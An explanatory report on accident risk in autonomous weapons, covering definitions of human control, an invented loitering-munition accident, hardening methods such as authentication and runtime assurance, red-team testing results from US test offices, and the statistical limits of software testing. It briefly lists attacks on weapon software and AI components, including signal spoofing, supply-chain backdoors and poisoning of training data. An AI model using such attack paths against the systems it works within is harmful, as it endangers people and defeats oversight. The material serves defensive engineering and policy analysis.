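# Cyber-hardening and software validation in autonomous weapons, and the accident risk they leave

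## What an accident with an autonomous weapon is, and the two safeguards

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Software selects the targets, so a software error or an intruder in the software can cause the weapon to attack the wrong thing. Engineers use two technical safeguards against this. They check that the software does what it should (verification and validation), and they protect it against attack (cyber-hardening). Both make accidents rarer, but experts dispute whether they could ever rule accidents out. Following that dispute requires a few terms that people often confuse.

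### An invented case

In this invented case, an army launches a loitering munition to destroy enemy air-defence radars along a coast. The munition is a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and then dives into it. Before launch, the commander draws a box on the map, 20 kilometres on each side. The software may attack only inside the box, and only radars whose signals match an entry in its library. The box matters because an allied unit 6 kilometres north of it runs a radar of the same make as the enemy's.

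The aircraft estimates its position from satellite navigation signals and, separately, from measurements of its own motion (an inertial estimate). Satellite positions are sometimes wrong, so the software's specification, the written statement of what it must do, requires it to reject any satellite position more than 500 metres from the inertial estimate. The programmer coded that rule for normal flight but left it out for the first satellite position received after a loss of signal.

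For two years nothing happens. Then one munition loses the signal behind a ridge, and the first position it receives afterwards is 9 kilometres too far south. The software accepts it and resets the inertial estimate to match. Under the 500-metre rule, the software then rejects every correct position, because each is 9 kilometres from the estimate. The munition now flies its patrol 9 kilometres north of where it should be. It picks up the allied radar, finds a match in its library, calculates that the radar is inside the box, and dives, killing three soldiers.

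### Who picks the target

Most of the vocabulary comes from US policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) interprets the two definitions as having the same meaning, since the newer text defines an operator as a person.

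In the directive, "select" means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation of tanks. A type of tank does not count as a specific group. In the invented case, the commander chose a type of radar and an area, but the software chose the individual radar. The software therefore selected the target, which makes the munition an autonomous weapon even though a person set all its criteria.

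Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, sorts human control into three degrees:

- In semi-autonomous operation the machine stops and waits for a person's approval before it goes on. People call this having a human "in the loop".
- In supervised autonomous operation the machine goes on by itself unless a person steps in to halt it (a human "on the loop").
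- In fully autonomous operation no person can watch the machine and correct it while it performs the task (a human "out of the loop").

The directive counts both supervised and fully autonomous weapons as autonomous weapons, because both can attack without further human input. It counts a homing missile that flies on alone after launch as semi-autonomous if an operator picked the target beforehand. Scharre classes HARM, a missile that homes in on radar signals, as semi-autonomous, and Harpy, a loitering munition that searches a wide area for radars, as fully autonomous. Both attack radars, but only with HARM does a person choose the particular radar.

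A human in the loop might not have saved the three soldiers, because the operator's screen would have drawn on the same false position and shown a radar of the right type inside the box. Scharre grants that a person in or on the loop may learn of a failure only after it has happened. That person can still limit the damage. Suppose the army had launched twelve of these munitions that day, all with the same software and due to pass the same ridge. An operator who has to approve each attack, and who hears that the first one hit an ally, can refuse the other eleven. With a supervised weapon, the operator has to notice the trouble, understand it and act before the next dive, and the weapon may well be faster. Scharre compares this to handing the steering wheel to an inattentive passenger in dense motorway traffic, which gives only "the illusion of control". With the fully autonomous version, nobody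 can intervene until the munitions have finished.

None of this vocabulary is settled law. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that states had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Tan (2026) makes much the same complaint in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. US policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* tried to correct that belief before the 2023 revision.

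The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to look ahead to systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in June 2026. This would move people from being in the loop to being on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

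In the same month, a presidential memorandum ordered the secretary of defense to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls for the new definition to cover the software that fuses sensor data and picks targets, as well as the drone or missile that carries out the strike. If software that stays on a server selects targets before launch, a definition based on what a weapon does after launch may miss some of the ways things can go wrong. UNIDIR anticipated this gap in 2016.

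### Fault, failure, accident, attack

What happened to the allied radar crew is an unintended engagement, which the Department of Defense defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. The definition includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, so a dive into the intended radar also counts if it kills more bystanders than those limits permit. Because the definition depends on intent, a commander who deliberately orders an unlawful strike that goes as ordered has committed a crime but has not caused an unintended engagement.

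The 2012 definition, which Scharre quotes, referred to force "resulting in damage", and the 2023 text drops those words. A munition that dives at the allied radar and misses therefore falls under the new definition but not the old one. The old wording is more useful for discussing accidents because people want to avoid damage.

A fault is a mistake in the software, in this case the missing check. A failure is the wrong behaviour that follows when conditions activate the fault, in this case flying and attacking 9 kilometres off. The fault was there from the day the programmer finished the code, but it had no effect for two years, and many faults never have any. A clean service record is therefore weaker evidence that software is free of faults than it seems, because the conditions that would activate a fault may not have arisen yet.

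Besides software faults, the directive lists human error, broken communications, cyber-attack, tampering in the supply chain, jamming, decoys and unexpected situations on the battlefield as sources of failure. UNIDIR, which borrows the 2012 version of that list, adds that a failed system may keep functioning "in a very altered way". The munition did this when it navigated, searched, matched and dived without trouble but in the wrong place.

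UNIDIR counts a failure as an accident only if it harms people whom nobody meant to harm, or harms people at a time or place nobody intended. A slightly wider definition is more practical, because an army also wants to avoid wrecking an allied radar with no crew inside. In this report, an accident is an unintended engagement, or a loss of control, that the weapon's own side did not want, whatever the cause.

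"Whatever set it off" includes the enemy, and people most often misunderstand each other on this point. Suppose there is no ridge in the invented case. Instead, an enemy unit jams the satellite signal for a minute and then transmits a false one that puts the aircraft 9 kilometres too far south (this is called spoofing). The same line of code accepts the false signal and the same crew dies. This is an attack by the enemy, who intended it, and also an accident for the army that launched the munition, which did not want it. The missing check is a vulnerability, meaning a fault or design weakness that an attacker can use, and the enemy used it without breaking into the aircraft's computer.

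So the same fault can cause an accident under certain conditions and also let an intruder in. Scharre gives a real example of each risk. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. Testing had not caught this problem, even though the date line was well known. In 2015, two hackers showed that they could use software vulnerabilities to take over the transmission, steering and brakes of certain cars on the road.

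The ridge and the bad first position may take years to coincide by chance. An adversary who knows about the fault can make them coincide at a chosen moment, and for all twelve aircraft at once. The failure rate that engineers measure on a test range with no adversary therefore gives little idea of the rate in a war against a competent one.

### What each safeguard is for

Verification means checking that software meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specified system does what its users need in real use. The directive requires both, along with cybersecurity, but its glossary doesn't define verification or validation, so these are the usual engineering definitions.

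The missing check is a verification problem because the code broke a rule in the specification. An engineer who feeds the software a bad position just after a loss of signal will see the violation at once, but it is hard to think of that test among all the others one could run.

Suppose the engineers find and fix the fault, and the code now matches the specification exactly. The specification describes an enemy radar by two numbers, the frequency of its pulses and the number of pulses per second. The box contains a small civilian airfield whose weather radar falls within the limits for both. The munition stays inside the box, finds a signal that matches, and destroys the weather radar.

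The software in this second story has no coding fault, so it would rightly have passed verification. The mistake is in the specification, which does not match what the commander wanted. Only validation has a chance of catching it, for example by flying the munition's receiver past the region's civilian radars and checking which ones it would attack. Scharre makes the general point that autonomous systems do "precisely what they are programmed to do", whether or not that is the right thing at that moment. The software only compared two numbers, whereas a human operator might have wondered why an air-defence radar was standing next to a control tower.

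The problem remains when a system learns its behaviour from data. UNIDIR quotes a group of AI researchers, writing in the same year, who name the wrong objective as a cause of accidents in machine learning, along with careless training and implementation errors.

Cyber-hardening means designing and maintaining a system so that it is harder to break into and an intruder can do less once inside. The munition could be designed to accept only navigation signals that carry a cryptographic signature, which an enemy cannot forge without the key. Designers could also separate the computer that handles radio signals from the one that arms the warhead, so that an intruder who controls the radio does not also control the weapon.

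The two safeguards overlap, but neglecting either one leaves an army exposed, because the same accident can result from a software flaw or from an attack. Restoring the missing check protects against both the ridge and the spoofer. But hardening would not have saved the weather radar, because there was no attack. And even perfect verification and validation offer no protection if an intruder replaces the software after testing.

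### Risk, and the claim in dispute

Risk, in Scharre's usage and in the directive's, has two parts: the probability of a failure and its consequences. Some invented numbers show why both matter. Suppose weapon A fails once in 1,000 missions and destroys one wrong vehicle when it does. Weapon B fails once in 100,000 missions, but it carries more ammunition and nobody can call it back, so a failure destroys 200. Expected losses per mission are

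- for A: 1/1,000 × 1 = 0.001 vehicles
- for B: 1/100,000 × 200 = 0.002 vehicles

B is a hundred times more reliable but, on average, twice as dangerous. The average also doesn't show that an army can absorb the occasional lost vehicle far more easily than the loss of 200 in an afternoon. Scharre calls the second factor the damage potential, the harm a failing weapon could do before someone stops it or it ceases to operate. Verification, validation and much of cyber-hardening mainly reduce the probability, while approval by a person, a small magazine or a short flight time mainly limits the consequences.

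The Department of Defense's directive aims to minimize the probability and consequences of failures, which its glossary defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. The department does not aim for zero unintended engagements. A weapon that never engaged a target would achieve that, but it would be useless. Officials have to decide whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the safeguards are in place.

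Scharre argues that better design, verification and validation, testing and user training reduce the risk of accidents but cannot remove it, because a complex weapon can interact with itself and its surroundings in more ways than anyone can check. Failures in such systems may be unlikely, he argues, but over a long enough time they are inevitable. He compares autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones that do the same job, and he assumes that the autonomous weapon works properly under most conditions, so his claim does not depend on poor engineering.

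## Protecting the weapon's software against attack

To change what a weapon's software does, an attacker has to get data into it. Data can enter through the weapon's radios and sensors, the equipment that mechanics plug into it, and the suppliers who write and update its code. Engineers call these openings the attack surface. Most hardening either shrinks that surface or makes what lies behind it less useful to an intruder.

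### Ways into a weapon

Suppose the operator of the loitering munition in the invented case can send it a new box or order it to fly home. An enemy who impersonates the operator can send the same orders. Even without impersonating the operator, an enemy may find a fault in the code that reads incoming messages and use a malformed message to make the onboard computer run the enemy's instructions.

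Before launch, a mechanic plugs in a laptop to load the map, the box and the radar library. If the laptop carries malware, the malware can reach the weapon through the cable. Suppliers have even closer access, since their code is inside the weapon from the start. Vignard points out in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 study for UNIDIR, that armies increasingly build weapons from civilian products and then have to retrofit military-level security onto parts that weren't designed for it. A supplier's component may contain a deliberate backdoor or an accidental flaw, and an attacker can use either. Updates are even more useful to an attacker, because they are meant to replace the weapon's code.

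An enemy can deceive a weapon's sensors without breaking into anything, as the false satellite signal in the invented case shows. Vignard quotes Scharre, who calls exploiting a system's predictable behaviour "behavioral hacking". An enemy who knows that the munition dives at every signal in its library could place a cheap transmitter next to a hospital. The munition would then dive at the transmitter, even though every part of its software worked as the programmers intended. An enemy can also use altered images to deceive a camera's image recognition.

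US testers work from a longer list in *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). The list includes contractors' networks, from which an enemy can steal the design, the "software factories" where programmers build and deliver code, and onboard data networks that don't use internet protocols. For AI, testers have to consider whether someone could poison the training data or extract a copy of the model.

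### What autonomy makes worse

Vignard sees no reason to expect autonomous weapons to be free of the vulnerabilities that testers keep finding in conventional ones. In her account, autonomy mostly makes intrusions harder to detect and respond to.

A driver can feel when the steering goes wrong, but the operators of an autonomous weapon are further away in distance and time, so a flaw that exists in every copy can stay hidden for longer. Ordinary software gives an idea of how long. Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that much of the internet relied on, existed for nearly two and a half years before anyone found it. Vignard also cites an estimate published by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that such flaws go unrepaired for ten months on average.

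Problems are even harder to notice in software that learns its behaviour. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a good move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts called "non-human". Vignard argues that operators who get used to surprises that turn out well lose one of the signs that something has gone wrong inside the weapon.

An underwater drone that waits out of contact on the seabed for six months gives an enemy much more opportunity to attack its software than a munition that flies for an hour. Vignard asks whether the drone's owners could patch it remotely, recall it, or at least shut it down safely if they learned in the second month that its software had a vulnerability, but leaves the question open. They may be unable to do any of these if the weapon keeps radio silence to avoid detection.

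Autonomy doesn't worsen every opening for attack equally. It makes false sensor signals more dangerous because it removes the person who might have wondered about the hospital. Suppliers and maintenance laptops are about equally dangerous to any modern weapon, except that an autonomous one contains more code. Autonomy may even make the radio link less of a weakness. A remotely piloted drone needs a steady stream of commands that an enemy can jam or imitate, while an autonomous weapon can operate without them. Vignard notes that some people use this as an argument for more autonomy.

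Her study rests on a meeting of experts and on comparisons with stock-market crashes, game-playing programs and conventional weapons. It includes no attack on an actual autonomous weapon, so it offers plausible mechanisms but no evidence of how often they would matter.

### What each defence stops and what it leaves

The easiest way to defend a weapon's software is to leave out components the weapon doesn't need. If a munition has no use for a wireless diagnostic port after it leaves the factory, engineers can remove the port, and attackers can no longer exploit flaws in its software, including those nobody has found yet. Few other defences work as reliably against unknown flaws. But a weapon that hunts radars needs a radar receiver, and a weapon that navigates needs some source of position, so some inputs always remain open to attack.

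The standard way to protect the radio link is to authenticate each order. The operator's station and the munition share a secret key. The station calculates a short code from the key and the text of the order, then sends both the order and the code. The munition repeats the calculation and ignores the order if the codes differ. A running number in each order lets the munition reject a genuine order that an enemy has recorded and replayed. Authentication stops forgers who don't have the key, but it doesn't stop jamming or an intruder who has taken over the operator's station, whose orders will carry valid codes. An enemy may also recover a key from a munition that crashed without exploding, which is a reason to give each munition a different key.

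Signatures do a similar job for code. The manufacturer signs each program with a private key, and the munition holds only the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. At power-up, a small program that the manufacturer has fixed permanently in the chip checks the next program before starting it, that one checks the next, and so on up to the targeting software. Malware on the mechanic's laptop therefore can't install itself as part of the weapon's software, and altered code won't run after a restart. But a valid signature only shows where code came from. The program with the missing 500-metre check would have had a valid signature too. In an attack discovered in 2020, intruders slipped a backdoor into the build system of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and the company then signed the backdoor and sent it to thousands of customers as a regular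 update.

Many break-ins begin with a memory error. Programs in C and C++ can write past the end of the space they have set aside for a message, so an overlong message overwrites whatever is stored next, and an attacker can craft one that gives them control of the program. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors, either by rejecting the program before it runs or by halting it when it tries to write out of bounds. The gain is large, because Microsoft and Google have each reported that about 70% of the serious vulnerabilities in some of their large C and C++ products were memory errors. Rust doesn't help with old code that nobody has the money to rewrite, or with logic errors such as a forgotten distance check. The weapon also needs a backup that can take over if a program halts in flight.

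Least privilege extends the separation of radio and warhead to all of the software. Each part can access only what it needs for its job, so an intruder who takes over one part has to find a second flaw to get any further. This separation is only as reliable as the kernel, the core of the operating system that enforces it, which is why researchers mathematically proved one kernel, seL4, correct. An intruder can still do harm using the permissions of the part they control. For example, the navigation program is allowed to tell the targeting program where the munition is, and an intruder in the navigation program could repeat the accident with the allied radar using that permission alone.

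Supply-chain checks start with a bill of materials, a list of every library and chip in the weapon and where it came from. The US manual has testers use it to trace components and look for suppliers the government has barred. When a flaw in a library becomes public, the army can also use the list to find within minutes which weapons contain it. Knowing a component's origin doesn't help against an honest mistake by a respectable supplier, such as the Heartbleed bug, which would have passed any such check.

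Intrusion detection is meant to catch attacks that get past these defenses. Software monitors messages and memory for unusual activity and raises an alarm when it finds any. In an office network, a technician investigates the alarm, but in a munition that is out of contact, the software has to respond by itself, so the designers must decide how many good missions they are willing to lose to false alarms. The manual allows for an automated response by having testers evaluate whether the system reports an attack to a "responsible entity", which may be a machine.

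If the software does respond, it needs a safe state, such as disarming the warhead and flying home or ditching in the sea. Designers can add a small, simple monitor that overrules the complicated software when it leaves set limits, a technique called runtime assurance. The monitor limits the damage whatever the cause, so it helps against faults as well as intruders. It has two weaknesses. A monitor that checks whether the munition is inside its permitted area will be wrong if it relies on the same false position as the other software, so it needs its own source of position data. An enemy who learns what triggers the safe state can also trigger it on purpose to abort the whole attack.

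These defences often don't fail independently, so together they can stop fewer attacks than their individual success rates suggest. If their failures were independent, three defences that each stop nine attacks in ten would let only one attack in a thousand through. But an intruder who steals the manufacturer's signing key gets past both the check on updates and the check at start-up. In 2017 the chair of the UN talks on autonomous weapons asked whether anyone could make such machines foolproof against hacking. Vignard reports that the answer from industry experts appears to be a clear no, and supports this with a remark from one security company's data scientist. The philosopher Michał Klincewicz reaches a similar conclusion based on the amount of code these weapons need.

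### How testers attack a weapon

US testers attack a weapon in two rounds. In the cooperative round, they work alongside the developers, have access to the design, code and passwords, and look for as many weaknesses as they can so that the developers can fix them. In the adversarial round, a red team (testers who attack a system with its owner's permission) uses the methods of a particular enemy while an ordinary crew tries to carry out a mission. This round shows which of the many flaws found in the first would make the mission fail, and whether anyone would notice the attack.

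The 2026 manual governs cyber tests during development, which are in addition to the later operational tests. It requires testing, fixing and retesting throughout the weapon's life, with testers who are independent of the developers. Cooperative and adversarial testers may share one event ("purple team testing") if they don't interfere with each other. Before the testers start, experts may search the weapon for malicious code already in it.

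Some of the rules seem to be responses to past evasions. A test plan may not leave out a component because it has known weaknesses, and testers may not change the plan because they know a component will fail. They must examine what happens when an attacker uses several weaknesses at once, and they must test with poor or broken communications. After a repair, they check that it hasn't introduced a new weakness. The manual lists eleven kinds of change whose effect on the risk they must assess, including a new software release, a change in the supply chain, and a new method of attack, which counts even if the weapon itself hasn't changed.

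For autonomous systems, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers developmental test and evaluation, adds runtime assurance and continuous testing to adversarial testing. It aims for data that support task-by-task certification, so officials could approve a weapon for one job without approving it for all others.

A red team that breaks into the weapon's software shows that it is vulnerable, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it is secure, because the team has a limited test period and an enemy may have years. The team must also follow rules that the weapon's owner has agreed to, including lists of targets it may not attack.

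### What the tests found

In fiscal year 2013, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) counted 400 vulnerabilities in 33 systems. According to Defense Daily, about 90% of them could have been found during development. After a review in 2014, the office's director concluded that nearly all the weapons tested were significantly vulnerable to cyber-attack.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, brought the problem to wider attention in 2018. The Defense Department was then planning to spend about $1.66 trillion on its portfolio of major weapons, according to HSToday's *Defense Dept. Just Beginning to Grapple with Scale of Weapon-Systems Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*. GAO reviewed test results from 2012 to 2017 and found that testers had routinely discovered mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons under development.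 In one case, two testers needed an hour to get into a weapon and a day to take full control of it. In another, the developers had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. This last result is perhaps the most worrying, because testing improves security only if developers fix the vulnerabilities it reveals.

The newest figures appear somewhat better. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rates 6 of 12 systems as survivable, 2 as partially survivable and 4 as not survivable. In the previous nine years, the office rated 40 of 132 (30%) as survivable. Survivability also covers missiles, jamming and other threats, but the six systems that fell short in the FY 2025 report did so mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities.

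Twelve systems are too few to establish an improvement from 30% to 50%. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%, and they weren't random, since they were the systems whose evaluations came due that year. DOT&E considered the testing fully adequate in only 16 of 26 system evaluations, and the limitations it lists include networks and subsystems that cyber testers were not allowed to test. None of these figures separates autonomous weapons from the rest, so they show how well the department hardens weapons in general. Autonomous weapons are built by the same companies and tested on the same ranges, so there is little reason to expect them to be much better protected.

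Meanwhile, the test office has shrunk since the secretary of defense ordered it to cut civilian staff in May 2025. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian positions before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The office's cyber assessment programme fell from 10 positions to 5 but recovered to 9. The number of weapons and other programmes under the office's oversight dropped from 265 to 173 within a year, though this somewhat overstates the loss because the office merged some entries on its list. Still, Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's judgement that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight".

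The people who use the weapons also have to understand the findings. Pentagon official David McKeown complained that the department publishes its cyber analysis of a weapon, but regional commanders don't really understand what it means for their missions (Breaking Defense, 2025). Commanders who know that a munition's radio is vulnerable can, for example, keep the munition away from an enemy who is good at radio attacks, but they probably won't do so if they have only seen a list of technical flaws.

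### When machines look for the flaws

Until recently, finding a vulnerability took a skilled person weeks or months. DARPA tried to change that in 2016 with a contest in which machines had to patch flaws in their own software within seconds, without human help, while looking for flaws in their opponents' software. Vignard records that the makers of the winning system, Mayhem, then received a Pentagon contract to search military software for flaws.

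DARPA wrote artificial programs for that contest. For its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, it used real open-source software and planted flaws in it. The finalists' systems, which combined language models with older analysis tools, found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the software. The average task cost about $150. Attackers benefit from the same progress. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2025 that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024.

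Whether this favours the weapon's defenders depends a great deal on when they find the flaw. They have the advantage while the weapon is still in development, because they own the source code and design documents, can look for flaws as long as they like, and can remove a flaw from every copy. The enemy has to obtain the program first, although it may be able to recover it from a dud munition, and anyone can get the open-source parts.

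The defender's position looks worse after the weapon is delivered, because fixes take longer to install. Suppose researchers publish a flaw in a library that both a phone and a munition use. The phone's maker takes two weeks to send out a fix. The army takes a year, because it has to test the munition again and send mechanics round the depots to load the fix. If enemies need six months to turn the flaw into a working attack, the phone is never exposed and the munition is exposed for six months. If AI cuts the six months to one week, the phone is exposed for one week and the munition for nearly the whole year.

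AI can also write the patch faster, but the retesting took the year. That retesting is justified, because a hasty patch to targeting software can itself cause an accident. So defenders probably gain on weapons still in development and lose on those already in depots. An army could shift the balance by automating much of the retesting, or by designing new weapons so that crews can load a signed update in the field, though neither would help the seabed drone that nobody can contact.

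### Cutting the radio link

A munition could be built without a radio and given its orders before launch, so that nobody could hack it through a radio link afterwards. This is a reasonable application of the principle of leaving things out, and it removes the opening that an enemy can reach from furthest away.

Scharre objects that malware can still reach a weapon that has no radio link, and that its operator can no longer recall it. Stuxnet is the best-known example of malware reaching an isolated system. It made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin until they broke, although the plant's control computers had no internet connection. It most likely arrived on a USB stick. A munition without a radio link would still be exposed through its suppliers and its mechanic's laptop, and it would still receive satellite signals.

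How much the loss of recall matters depends on how likely the various causes are, and a rough calculation helps. Take the twelve munitions from the invented case. Let h be the chance that an enemy takes over all twelve through the radio link, and c the chance that all twelve go wrong for any other reason, such as the missing check. Assume that an operator with a working link can stop the other eleven after the first wrong attack, unless the enemy controls the link. The expected number of wrong attacks is then

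- with the link: 12h + c
- without the link: 12c

Keeping the link is better as long as h is less than 11/12 of c, which roughly means that a hack through the radio is less likely than all other causes combined. If h is 1 in 10,000 and c is 1 in 2,000, both invented values, keeping the link leads to 0.0017 wrong attacks per mission and cutting it leads to 0.006, about three and a half times as many. If h were 1 in 1,000, cutting the link would roughly halve the number of wrong attacks.

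Jamming weakens the case for the link. If the enemy blocks the recall order half the time, the link is worth keeping only if h is below about 46% of c. If the munitions dive within seconds of each other, no operator can recall anything in time, so the link brings danger and little benefit. Nobody has published values of h and c for a real weapon, and h depends on the enemy as much as on the weapon.

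As a middle option between a full command link and none, engineers could build a receiver that accepts only one authenticated order, to break off and fly home. An enemy who forged that order would end the mission but could not choose a new target. The receiver would still need a little code to read outside messages, and a fault in that code could let an attacker into the weapon's software. But there would be far less code to check than in a full command link, and programmers could write it in a memory-safe language and isolate it from the fuze.

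## What software testing can and cannot show

Someone has to check the recall receiver's code, however little there is. Most checking means running the software and comparing what it does with what it should do. A wrong result reveals a fault, but passing every test doesn't prove that none remain, because the software may later face a situation that nobody tried. How much confidence passing the tests justifies depends on how many situations the testers tried and how they chose them.

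### From the desk to the test range

The Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024), a manual that also covers the software inside weapons, lists the tests for each phase from initial coding to use in service. The position check from the invented case illustrates what the main kinds of test catch.

Before anyone runs the code, a second programmer checks it against the specification. This code review is a good opportunity to find the missing 500-metre check early, because a reviewer who checks every rule may notice that one case has no code. Reviewers are worse at finding faults that involve two distant parts of a program, or tiny errors that add up over hours.

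The programmer also writes unit tests, each of which runs one small part of the program by itself. A unit test might feed in a position 600 metres off and check that the answer is "reject". Unit tests catch wrong arithmetic and reversed comparisons, but they can't catch a disagreement between parts, such as a navigation program that sends heights in feet to a targeting program that reads them as metres. Integration tests run the parts together and can catch such disagreements.

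Next, engineers load the software onto the munition's real computer and connect it to a simulator that produces satellite signals and radar pulses and calculates how the aircraft would move (hardware-in-the-loop simulation). Some faults don't appear until this stage. A calculation that takes 5 milliseconds on a desktop computer may take 60 on the munition's slower processor, which can't keep up with incoming positions. Engineers can also fly the simulated munition behind the ridge a thousand times without losing an aircraft. But the simulator only produces signals that its builders thought to include. The manual requires the department to verify, validate and accredit any simulation critical to a test's goals.

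In field trials, the munition flies over a test range with an inert warhead. This exposes the software to conditions that nobody simulated, such as a radar signal that reaches the receiver twice because a hillside reflects it. Few field trials are run because they are expensive, and safety rules stop testers from trying some of the most dangerous conditions. The manual requires operational tests to involve trained users and "contested, congested, and constrained" conditions. These tests have the best chance of revealing a wrong specification, like the one that matched the weather radar. Users can sometimes catch such a mistake earlier, because developers show them the software after each short round of programming and, according to the manual, they may then realise that it does what they asked for but not what they wanted.

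After every change, testers repeat earlier tests to see whether the change has broken something that used to work (regression testing). The manual lists regression tests in three phases and calls for as much automation as possible. A computer can repeat 10,000 unit tests overnight, but no army repeats 200 field trials for each update. A weapon in service therefore often runs newer software than the version tested in the field trials.

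### How much of the code the tests reached

Testers measure how thorough their tests were by recording which parts of the code the tests ran. The simplest measure, statement coverage, is the share of statements that ran at least once. Branch coverage (called decision coverage in the manual) measures whether each decision in the code came out both ways. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, also requires tests showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome while the other conditions stay the same.

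Suppose the programmer wrote the position check to mark the position as accepted, then change the mark to rejected if the position is more than 500 metres off and the munition is in normal flight. Three tests are enough for all three measures.

| Test | More than 500 m off? | Normal flight? | Code's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | reject | reject |
| 2 | no | yes | accept | accept |
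| 3 | yes | no, signal just returned | accept | reject |

Test 1 alone achieves full statement coverage because it runs every statement. Tests 1 and 2 together achieve full branch coverage but still miss the fault. MC/DC also requires test 3, because only tests 1 and 3 together show that the second condition can change the decision's outcome, and test 3 exposes the fault.

But MC/DC works here only because of how the programmer arranged the code. Suppose the program first checks whether the signal has just returned and, if so, accepts the position. Otherwise, it checks whether the position is more than 500 metres off. This version behaves identically, but a tester can now reach full MC/DC with one accurate position just after a signal loss, plus one accurate and one inaccurate position in normal flight. The program handles all three correctly, so the tests miss the fault. Coverage measures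 how much of the existing code the tests ran, and the fault is a missing check on positions received just after a signal loss.

The manual's glossary mentions statement, decision and condition coverage but not modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which the civil aviation standard DO-178C requires for software whose failure could be catastrophic. The requirement is sensible because testing gives no evidence about how code behaves if no test has run it. But full coverage is a minimum, and it is little help in estimating how often the software will fail.

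### Why nobody can try everything

Suppose the munition's behaviour depends on 40 independent yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it has a satellite signal, is inside the box or has a low battery. These can combine in 2^40 ways, or about 1.1 trillion. At a thousand tests per second, trying them all would take 35 years. A thousand times more computing power would cut that to under two weeks, but even at that speed, adding 20 conditions would raise it to about 36,000 years. Real software has far more than 60 conditions, and many of its inputs are numbers with millions of possible values. The order of events also matters, because the munition's estimate of its position depends on everything that has happened since launch.

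In 2015, the office of the US Air Force's chief scientist also concluded that autonomous software has "simply too many possible states" to test each one, in a passage that Scharre quotes.

Testers therefore choose which inputs to try. Equivalence partitioning, one method in the manual, divides the inputs into groups that the software should treat alike and tries at least one from each. Combinatorial testing, another method, tries combinations of a few conditions at a time. Nine well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values among 40 yes-or-no conditions. The fault in the position check needs only two conditions (a recent signal loss and a large error), so those nine tests would activate it.

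Tests that cover every pair of listed conditions would miss some faults that need three conditions at once, and any fault that depends on an unlisted condition. Someone also has to know the right result for each test, which is harder for abnormal behaviour, and most accidents begin with abnormal behaviour. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which engineers obtained test procedures and expected results more easily for a component's normal behaviour than for its abnormal behaviour.

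### What a clean run of trials proves

If testers can't try everything, they can try a random sample of missions and estimate how often the software fails. Let p be the unknown probability that the munition fails on one mission. If the trials are independent and represent real missions, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n.

Now look for the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

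- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n

If a munition completes n test missions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failure. A hundred failure-free trials support a claim that the munition fails on at most 3% of missions. A claim of one failure in 1,000 missions requires about 3,000 failure-free trials, and a claim of one in a million requires about three million, which would take about 820 years at ten flights a day. A single failure during testing raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

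The trials also have to be independent. Twelve munitions running the same software and flying past the same ridge on the same afternoon are closer to one trial than to twelve. After a software change, the count strictly speaking restarts at zero, unless the engineers have other reasons to believe the change was harmless.

A clean run of trials proves little. If an assessor starts out considering every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, then after n clean trials they should give only about even odds that the next n missions will all be clean. On this reasoning, an army that flew 100 perfect trials and then launched 100 munitions would have about a 50% chance of at least one failure.

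The problem first became pressing in civil aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that they began their work because some safety-critical systems were required to fail less than once in a billion hours. Under the 3/n rule, supporting a claim that a system meets this requirement takes three billion hours of operation without a failure. A thousand copies running day and night would need 342 years to reach that total.

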